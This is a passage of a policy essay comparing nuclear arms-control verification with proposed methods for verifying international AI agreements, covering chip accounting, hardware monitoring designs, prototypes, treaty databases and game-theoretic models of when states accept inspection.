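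Chip accounts also reveal less than uranium accounts do. If a state makes a bomb from declared uranium, it has to remove the uranium, which leaves a shortage in the accounts. But it can train a forbidden model without moving any chips or breaking their seals, then return the chips to permitted work. Baker therefore calls chip accounts helpful but not sufficient.

A register of chips and their locations would not show that one AI developer had taken over the use of another's computers. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

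A trained model is also easier to hide than a bomb, because it is a file that people can copy. Inspectors who find an illegal stock of plutonium can seal it, but if they find an illegal training run after it has finished, they may be too late to stop the model from spreading. They would therefore have to detect a violation during training. This is a stricter deadline than the IAEA's, which is to detect missing material before a state can turn it into a weapon.

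Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were computing. Nuclear inspectors have never had to do this, and Baker says that nuclear arms control offers "no obvious analogues" for it. Missile inspectors could confirm a limit by counting objects, but counting chips can't show whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities or stopped training when it should have.

Baker replies to each of these points. Concentrated chip production partly makes up for the lack of physical traces, because monitors can follow chips from the few factories that make them. Baker does not claim that checks on chips would address every risk from AI, including the copying of models, but a treaty that cannot deal with copies is worth less. Baker says that the technical problems in checking computations are mostly about protecting privacy and keeping costs down, and that the first preparation already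 includes solving them.

The last reply keeps the argument consistent but narrows what it supports. If the preparation includes inventing a way to check computations without exposing them, the nuclear record suggests that states might tolerate inspectors who use such a method once it exists, but it provides no evidence that engineers can develop one.

### Progress on the two preparations

Evidence since 2023 suggests that the parts of Baker's scheme with nuclear precedents are much closer to ready than the parts without them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as possible now, and a chip registry as needing engineering work but no fundamental research. It says that built-in chip meters that count computations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research and development.

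It also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware features of this kind and another four years to spread them widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Older chips without the features would remain in use in the meantime, and inspectors would need another way to check them.

The nuclear record helps set a realistic standard for this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends that engineers make tampering visible to inspectors, as IAEA seals do. This is easier than preventing tampering by a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

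Baker's restriction to large training runs has become harder to defend. Developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when people use it, so less of a model's dangerous ability may come from training. They can also transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one without another large run. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but if the method works on a larger scale, a violator could avoid building the big data centres that are easiest to find by satellite.

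The second preparation, a modest first system, has made little progress. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain size, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. Both measures relied on the developers' own figures, and as of April 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had set up an independent technical way to check them. Future inspectors could still test self-reported figures, as the IAEA tests state declarations. The executive order also showed that a government can run a reporting system for computing power, but that the next government may not keep it.

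## Technical designs for verifying AI agreements

Baker's argument depends on somebody inventing a way to check what AI chips compute, and researchers have been working on this since 2023. Most of their published work describes systems that might do this and estimates how long each would take to build. No treaty uses any of these systems, so they have no record of violations caught and missed, as nuclear verification does. But the designs show how much of the job nuclear methods could do and how much needs new technology.

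### Shavit's plan for monitoring training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check whether anyone had trained a large model against agreed rules. The plan has four steps:

1. Each AI chip runs firmware, its basic built-in software, that copies part of the chip's memory at random moments. During training, this memory holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The firmware keeps a hash of each copy.
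2. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from an international directory of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The owner produces the transcript that matches each hash. On a set of computers that both sides trust, inspectors rerun short segments of the training to confirm that the transcript is genuine, and then check it against the rules. The owner's data never leave these computers.

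The third step draws most on nuclear practice. A group of governments would maintain the directory, much as the IAEA inspects on behalf of its members. An owner who did not want foreigners in a data centre could send the chosen chips to a neutral site, as IAEA inspectors send samples to a laboratory.

Shavit's sampling formula resembles Baker's, but it also allows for the chance that a chip used in a forbidden run has recorded no evidence of it. If a chip saves *f* copies a day on average and inspectors look at the last *T* days, the chance that it saved at least one is:

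1 − e^(−*fT*)

With one copy every ten days and monthly inspections, this is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent. Even copying this rarely would therefore add only about 5 percent to the number of chips inspectors must examine.

The plan would need a few hundred inspectors. Shavit imagines a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 (equivalent to 30 million H100s), and a limit of about 10^25 operations per training run. For a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With the equivalent of 52 million H100s, the number projected earlier for the end of 2026, it would take about 400. These estimates apply only to catching runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a copy of the model saved before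 a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation.

The fourth step needs a new method. Existing methods of proving how somebody trained a model relied on rules of thumb, and nobody had shown that they were secure against a determined state. Shavit suggests that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Firmware also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. The guarantee would then apply only to the chips an owner agreed to have monitored. IAEA safeguards in the nuclear-armed states have a similar weakness, since they cover only the facilities those states agree to submit.

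### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, look for methods that governments could use sooner. They consider three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known data centres are not carrying out large training runs, and making sure a safety test examines the model a developer actually uses.

Their most useful observation is that more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. A chip that reports its own location would be less intrusive, but it would need better security than current chips have. The missile treaties relied on the same trade-off, and inspectors who were allowed onto the bases achieved a lot with tape measures.

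Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. This makes sense because the IAEA has rarely found secret plants by itself. A remaining problem is that the first declaration has to cover chips that companies sold before the tracking began.

One of the more promising designs would limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. A slow connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger flow of data between chips that are training a model together. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code. In arms control terms, the limit would create distinguishability, because a data centre that serves users would differ physically from one that trains large models. But it would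 do little about abilities that a model gains from extra computing power while people are using it.

Another idea is a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They expect most of the other methods to need years of research.

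### Six layers of verification

Mauricio Baker returned to the subject at RAND, an American research organisation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from an IAEA framework and the familiar distinction between correct and complete declarations. They divide the work into four tasks:

- confirm that data centres did the computing their owners declared
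- confirm that this computing followed the rules
- confirm that the same data centres did no other large-scale computing
- confirm that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips

A violator has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation with three of the checks and a 30 percent chance with the fourth, a well-informed violator will target the fourth.

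Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which is supposed to cover all four tasks. They themselves draw the nuclear parallel for intelligence agencies. The other parallels in the table are looser.

| Layer | How it would work | Closest nuclear parallel | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they compute | Exchange of missile test data, recorded by the missile's own instruments | Current chips are not secure enough, and states may not trust the manufacturer |
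| Network taps | Devices read samples of the data that pass between chips | Monitors at the gates of missile factories | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work | IAEA instruments that count and measure material unattended | Inspectors can only estimate what a chip did |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Informal tips from dissidents | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
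| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | The 1946 consultants' expectation that inspectors would check people as well as accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and sensors | National technical means, and tips to the IAEA | Other states may not believe the findings |

The layers with the best nuclear precedents are not the most precise. They are intelligence gathering, which is already in use, and whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues argue that a large violation would be hard to keep secret because many people work on a leading model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger and still stayed hidden for years. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may soon do much of the development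 work, which would leave fewer people to report a violation.

Six layers may also provide less protection than six independent ones would. If each layer missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. But the three technical layers all need equipment that both sides trust, and the three human ones all depend on what a few people know and reveal. If the layers in each group always failed together, the six would catch no more than two independent layers, and one violation in four would escape. The failures within each group are probably partly related, but nobody has the data to say how closely.

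Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, visits to suspect sites and checks of building plans only as supplements to these layers. Nuclear arms control relied mainly on satellites and inspections. Their role differs here because analysts can count missile silos in satellite images but can't tell from them what a chip is computing.

### Evaluating a whole country

The IAEA responded to the problem of undeclared sites partly by looking at whole countries as well as individual facilities. It used to plan safeguards around each facility's characteristics, but by 2023 it had spent about a decade moving towards what Baker calls "state-level approaches". According to NTI's *IAEA Safeguards System*, the agency made clear in its report for 2005 that it would aim to check completeness in every state with a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement.

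About once a year, IAEA analysts use the comparison of sources described earlier to reach a conclusion about each country's nuclear programme. In a study of the IAEA's tools, Krawec adapts this method to AI and looks for counterparts to each tool in the development of models and the hardware they run on.

The IAEA checks whether nuclear material is missing by comparing a state's figures, including each plant's list of its material, with inspectors' measurements. An AI agency could likewise compare a country's declared chips with shipping records and the agency's own counts. If the country had imported far more chips than it declared, the agency would know something was wrong even if every declared data centre had passed inspection.

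The method can be no more reliable than the outside information it uses, and information about chips is still poor, as the estimates of China's stock show. Krawec also rates each tool individually, so the ratings do not show how reliable an overall judgement about a country would be.

AMC Insights proposes a different kind of country-wide monitoring, modelled partly on the network that detects nuclear tests. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteer. Seismic waves from nuclear tests cross borders without anyone's permission, but governments and companies would control most of the AI data and could stop sharing them. AMC Insights also warns that inspection rules would need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The procedures for inspecting chemical weapons, by contrast, date from 1997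 and still largely work.

### Readiness and cost

The most optimistic forecast comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It assesses which agreements states could verify under deliberately difficult assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work.

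| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

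Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements today. The verifiable agreements on their list are about sharing and pooling, but states could not yet verify most of those that restrict what rivals do, as nuclear arms control does.

The "yes" for data centres after five years depends on equipping them with special-purpose verification hardware. States would also need to build a "mutually verified data center", where inspectors could analyse a rival's confidential data without removing the data. Nuclear practice offers a modest precedent, since hosts already check the equipment that inspectors bring. But a radiation detector is far simpler than a computer that can rerun part of an AI training run, and much easier to check for hidden functions.

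The three reports have different publishers but share contributors. Scher contributed to the Oxford-led report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the RAND one. We should therefore not treat the reports' agreement that verification is feasible as three independent findings. The Oxford-led report also has a contributor from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, so nuclear specialists and AI researchers had begun to work together by 2025.

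*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a less hopeful picture. It rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include the chip meters and proofs of training mentioned earlier, and enforcement built into the hardware. The hard part is securing these mechanisms against a government that has the chip in its possession, rather than finding room for them on the chip. One design would put 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of less than 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

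Some of the more mature mechanisms have only passed easy tests. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but the users were not trying to hide anything. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody had systematically tested how well the software works when users try to hide their training. Hardware controls are practical because so few companies make advanced chips, but this concentration may not last much longer than the mechanisms take to develop.

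Cost estimates vary enormously with the method. Baker and colleagues calculate that if existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding devices to existing data centres should be much cheaper. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a verified deal between the United States and China to slow the development of superintelligence. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Shavit thought that developers would accept a 1 percent extra cost much more readily than a 20 percent one, so the plan would be affordable if the estimate is right. However, the estimate comes from supporters of the deal and covers equipment that nobody has yet produced in quantity.

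Research spending has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally. Even the higher total is less than a tenth of what the IAEA spends on verification in a year.

### Prototypes and trials

In an early trial, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, showed that the parties could inspect code in advance and then use it to run a safety test on confidential material. According to Lawfare, this improves on nuclear inspections because people notice and remember things they were not supposed to learn, while code can be written to keep only the result. The advantage is real, but the parties in this trial were willing partners, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security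 features of current chips would withstand a hostile state.

Researchers began testing some of the designs in the laboratory in 2026. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which limits on connection speed separated training from ordinary use, as Scher and Thiergart had calculated they would. Amodo Design, a hardware company, built a prototype that applies such a limit to a whole tray of chips.

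Amodo also supplied the equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), which tests whether the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip matches the work its owner has declared. The paper cites a review of methods for verifying nuclear warheads. Some of those methods test an object for agreed attributes, such as the presence of plutonium, while others compare its radiation with that of a known warhead, which serves as a template. Matching a chip's current to a declared task is similar to using a template. But the test used one chip with the sensors already in place, a much easier case than checking thousands of chips in a rival's data centre.

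Researchers have also worked on finding a computer that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would copy the traffic with optical splitters, which divide a beam of light and contain no electronics, so neither side would have to rely on the other's processors. The device would do roughly what the monitors did at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months, according to the paper.

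The design is meant to show whether a data centre did undeclared work. It does not show whether the declared work was allowed, which is harder to determine for many rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* raises the familiar objection that inspectors cannot measure AI capabilities as they measure nuclear material. The prototypes partly answer this objection, because computing leaves physical traces. But enforcing a rule against models with dangerous abilities would also require a reliable test for those abilities, which taps and sensors cannot provide.

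*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a system that rival states could add to existing data centres fairly quickly. Taps would record evidence of each piece of work, and inspectors would later rerun a random sample of the work on secure machines. If *n* random checks all match, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that the share of false records is below about 3/*n*, by the same formula applied earlier to the nuclear record.

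After 300 successful checks, the upper limit on the estimated error rate in a data centre's records is about 1 percent. AI inspectors could make thousands of checks a day, so they could measure the accuracy of those records far better than nuclear inspectors could measure their own success. But the result would apply only to work that the taps had recorded, and not to data centres without taps.

Most of this system still has to be built. Amodo has reviewed the 17 lines of engineering work it requires. The review found that most had not started or were not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates one of the taps in software.

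## Theory and treaty data on when states accept monitoring

Even if engineers build all of these devices, governments still have to let their rivals install them. Political scientists have studied when states accept monitoring by building formal models and comparing many weapons and treaties. Some of this work covers failed negotiations, which studies of working verification systems can easily omit.

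### Too little access or too much

Zaidi and Dafoe took their trade-off between transparency and security from a theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), which presents it as a game between two states. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals would usually both gain by agreeing to build fewer, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman find the common explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access. But inspectors may also learn how to attack the bases they visit, or how weak the army is.

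An agreement therefore has to give the verifier enough access to catch violations fairly reliably, or the inspected state will cheat. But that access must not reveal so many other secrets that the verifier would rather exploit them than keep the agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions can conflict. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch a violation, which rises as they get more access.

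- Compared with complying, the inspected state gains 3 if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. Cheating does not pay if 3(1 − *p*) ≤ 2*p*, so *p* must be at least 60 percent.
- The agreement is worth 3 to the verifier. The verifier could instead use what its inspectors learn to attack or outbuild the other state, which is worth 6*p*. It will keep the agreement only if 6*p* ≤ 3, so *p* can be at most 50 percent.

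No level of access is both high enough to deter the inspected state from cheating and low enough to keep the verifier from gaining by exploiting what it learns. At 55 percent, for example, access fails on both counts. Both governments can foresee this, so they don't sign an agreement.

| Change to the example | Lowest *p* that deters cheating | Highest *p* that is safe to allow | Agreement possible? |
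|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | No |
| Inspectors learn fewer secrets (worth 4*p*, not 6*p*) | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| Getting caught costs 4.5, not 2 | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| Banned items look like civilian ones, so inspectors need more access and learn more secrets (worth 12*p*) | 60% | 25% | No |

If satellites alone could catch 60 percent of violations, the states would not need inspectors and the upper limit would not matter. Coe and Vaynman give this explanation for agreements that rely only on national technical means.

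In Coe and Vaynman's full model, the game repeats, and the inspected state can shut inspectors out before it starts to rearm. They also show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm. Surprisingly, if inspections revealed nothing except violations, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the verifier would see rearmament as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing.

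This result assumes that enough access always makes detection certain. The assumption is plausible for tanks, but not yet for AI training, because nobody has a proven way to check what a hostile state's chips are computing. For AI, the lower limit could be impossible to reach even if the inspected state had no other secrets to protect.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. The first is the dispute over Iraq's weapons between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, almost always at presidential palaces and Special Security Office sites. That office hid the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams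 and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The case is a reason not to treat every refusal as proof of a violation. A government that turned inspectors away from a data centre might be training a forbidden model, or it might be protecting its intelligence service's files.

Coe and Vaynman go further and say that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is hard to establish, because Washington wanted Saddam gone for more than one reason and might have invaded even with better inspections.

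The second period is between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties had no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would expose how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". An inspection could have shown France that Britain could not keep its promise of protection against Germany.

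The third period is the Cold War. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The second round produced narrower inspections and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

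These three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which Coe and Vaynman take as a sign that the trade-off explains many failures. But most of that spending came from a few great powers, so the figure doesn't measure what share of failed negotiations the theory explains. The INF case also has a rival explanation. The Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted better relations, and a government that wants an agreement may worry less about spies.

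### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states can control some dual-use technologies and not others. It identifies two properties that matter, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what an item looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

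Low distinguishability means that inspectors need more access to achieve a given *p* in the example above. High integration makes that access more dangerous, because an inspector who comes to see one thing can learn about many others, which raises the value of the secrets exposed.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, including some that states never agreed to limit. They split some technologies into periods because the technology changed, which made 29 episodes in total.

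| Type of technology | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Few obstacles | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6 | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | National intelligence or restricted inspections | 16 | Warships |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | 5 | Cyberweapons |

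They judge that 23 of the episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. None contradicts it, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same researchers coded the technologies and judged the outcomes. They also expect only "modest" prospects for two of the four types, which fits success and failure about equally well. For example, they count the failure to limit missiles in the 1960s as strong support. The dead zone is a more specific prediction, but the evidence for it comes from only five episodes.

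The two theories also disagree about the missile case. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers limited them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites.

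Both changes probably helped, but they suggest different priorities for AI. Governments should invest in better ways to observe data centres if sensors mattered more. If recognisable missiles mattered more, governments should instead require permitted data centres to differ physically from restricted ones, as the proposed limits on connections between chips would.

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face insurmountable challenges. Inspectors cannot tell military AI from civilian AI without examining the software, and military AI is likely to spread through so many other systems that states will not allow that examination. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, and accept that other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

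Vaynman and Volpe's data do not test this forecast, because they exclude technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, and technologies that merely improve other weapons. AI chips are therefore not among the cases. Vaynman and Volpe say that including such technologies would seem to add evidence for the dead zone, because no agreements limit them, but that this evidence would be misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting them.

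The forecast also concerns rules that permit civilian AI and restrict military AI, whereas Baker's sample rules, such as a cap on the size of training runs, would apply to both. Inspectors would need to tell large runs from small ones but could ignore their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody would have had to tell a truck from a military vehicle. In both cases, a rule that is easier to check may harm the civilian economy more than governments will accept.

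### Applying distinguishability to AI

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the idea to foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, argues that distinguishability varies over a model's development and use. Hickey rates it very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, and medium for the software built around a model. The rating is high for military hardware that uses a model, since a missile launcher is easy to tell apart from an office computer.

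This usefully corrects the tendency to treat AI as one technology. Hickey also suggests measuring the ratio of military to civilian gains as civilian capability improves. The ratio was low in 2024 because armed forces had integrated few of these models. If it approached one, every commercial advance would also be a military advance, and a rival would have reason to fear it even if the developer had no military plans.

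Hickey uses the INF Treaty as a case study and argues that it worked because both sides thought the missiles were destabilising and were confident they could recognise them. Hickey draws four proposals from it: red lines for military competition, more sharing of information, AI tools to help analyse satellite and sensor data, and limits on particular weapons.

One way to check the red lines would be a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. States would test each other's models for dangerous abilities without seeing how the developers built them. But Hickey notes that the results could be sensitive. A government might not want its rival to know that a model can find mobile nuclear launchers. Tests also provide no information about models a state has hidden, the same completeness problem the IAEA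 faced in Iraq.

The INF Treaty is an odd choice for studying dual use, because its inspectors had to tell one military missile from another and never had to decide whether something was civilian. The treaty is better evidence for rules that separate permitted from banned weapons than for the harder dual-use problem in the title of Hickey's paper. Hickey does recognise one limit of the comparison, the familiar problem that a weapon's owner can easily change its software.

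### What the Uppsala treaty data show

The Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements. On 13 and 14 April 2026 it held a research sprint where 19 teams used the database to study AI governance, according to its *Events & Outreach*. About 60 people took part, including arms control professionals and graduate students.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It groups inspectors by where they come from: the other parties to the treaty, a new body that the treaty creates, or an existing body.

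In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases, and an international body inspects them in 4.9 percent. In treaties among many states, an international body does so in 47.4 percent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this difference that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate.

The pattern makes sense, since a hundred states could hardly all inspect one another. But if the comparison includes all 99 mechanisms, the percentages must mean that international bodies ran 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. With only 3 bilateral cases, one more or one fewer would change the ratio a great deal. In that case, international bodies also did not run 20 of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, so the data show that such bodies are common but don't show that they are necessary. Mechanisms in the same treaty also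 aren't independent, because the same negotiators wrote them.

All 10 promises not to interfere with national technical means, and all 7 bans on concealment, come from bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty should include a promise of non-interference, which would be new. International bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. This is a weaker guide than it looks, because those bodies mostly watch fixed civil sites or listen for explosions, while the superpowers had good reason not to put cameras in each other's missile bases.

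They also point out that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 1946 consultants doubted that able people would want to be inspectors at all. An AI agency would have the same problem and also have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects.

A second team asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

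- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- how independent the inspectors are
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, and automatic inspections and coverage of stages each have a weight of 1.5. The other two features have lower weights.

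| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues call the relationship messy and think politics explains much of the remaining variation. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the power and the motive to demand strict checks from the other. For AI, the researchers expect governments to accept reporting duties more readily than deep access to models and data.

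The scores describe treaty texts, not how well cheating was detected, and some are hard to believe. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers from its leading members inspect any station at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. Users can change the weights in an online tool, which is a sensible way to handle such judgements, but changing them cannot correct a badly measured feature.

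Wan and colleagues consider automatic triggers for inspections and deep access the most important features of a monitoring regime. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect's patron is a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

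This would remove one political obstacle, but a state could still refuse entry, and frequent false alarms would soon discredit the system. Another sprint study, Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, compares the triggers in nuclear agreements with those in chemical and biological ones. It includes only agreements since 1963 that the United States, Russia or China signed. That focus suits AI, since any serious agreement would need the great powers, but it leaves few treaties to compare.

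Two days is enough to find patterns in an existing database, but not to recheck its coding or separate one cause from another. Bilateral treaties, for instance, are mostly US-Soviet nuclear arms agreements, so it is hard to tell from the data whether their strict inspections are due to the number of parties, the type of weapon or the two countries involved.

### How long a pause can last

A country that agreed to pause AI development would also need time to respond if its rival secretly resumed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time shrinks as the pause continues. In the model, two countries pause research on more capable AI while one is six months ahead, but they keep installing computing power, which doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the more computing power a country that cheated could use and the faster it could catch up.

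The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that spread from the leader. If it cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If both sides complied for a year first, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. Suppose compliance by both sides is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If a country cheats, monitors discover it at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country must find out within a window of *w* months to respond in time. The chance that the cheat escapes is e^(−*mw*). Complying pays at least as well as cheating if:

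2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*)

This gives *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, while the agreement raises it by only 1.5 compared with a race. Each country will therefore reject any *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The two limits are equal when *w* is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

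| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

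The dates depend on the payoffs, which Gan chose as illustrations. In another version, Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in the underlying scenario. A race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and stops being possible after 10.4 months.

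Deterring cheating is also a low standard. At the start of the pause, the lowest level of monitoring that deters it would catch only 32 percent of secret programmes in time. To catch 90 percent, monitors would need an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would accept. The model assumes that governments calculate correctly and that monitors never raise a false alarm. A government that cheated because it underestimated the risk of getting caught would probably succeed.

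The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory. Yet by Gan's numbers, a leader that waited for the scheduled end of a 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts. The time until a rival overtakes the leader matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it in a conflict.

In the model, growth in computing power shortens the time to respond, and this result seems the most likely to hold under other assumptions. A pause would therefore be more stable if it also stopped countries from adding chips. The follower's 12 months in the model would then not shrink. Chip accounts, the part of Baker's scheme with the closest nuclear precedent, could be enough to check such a limit, at least for declared chips.

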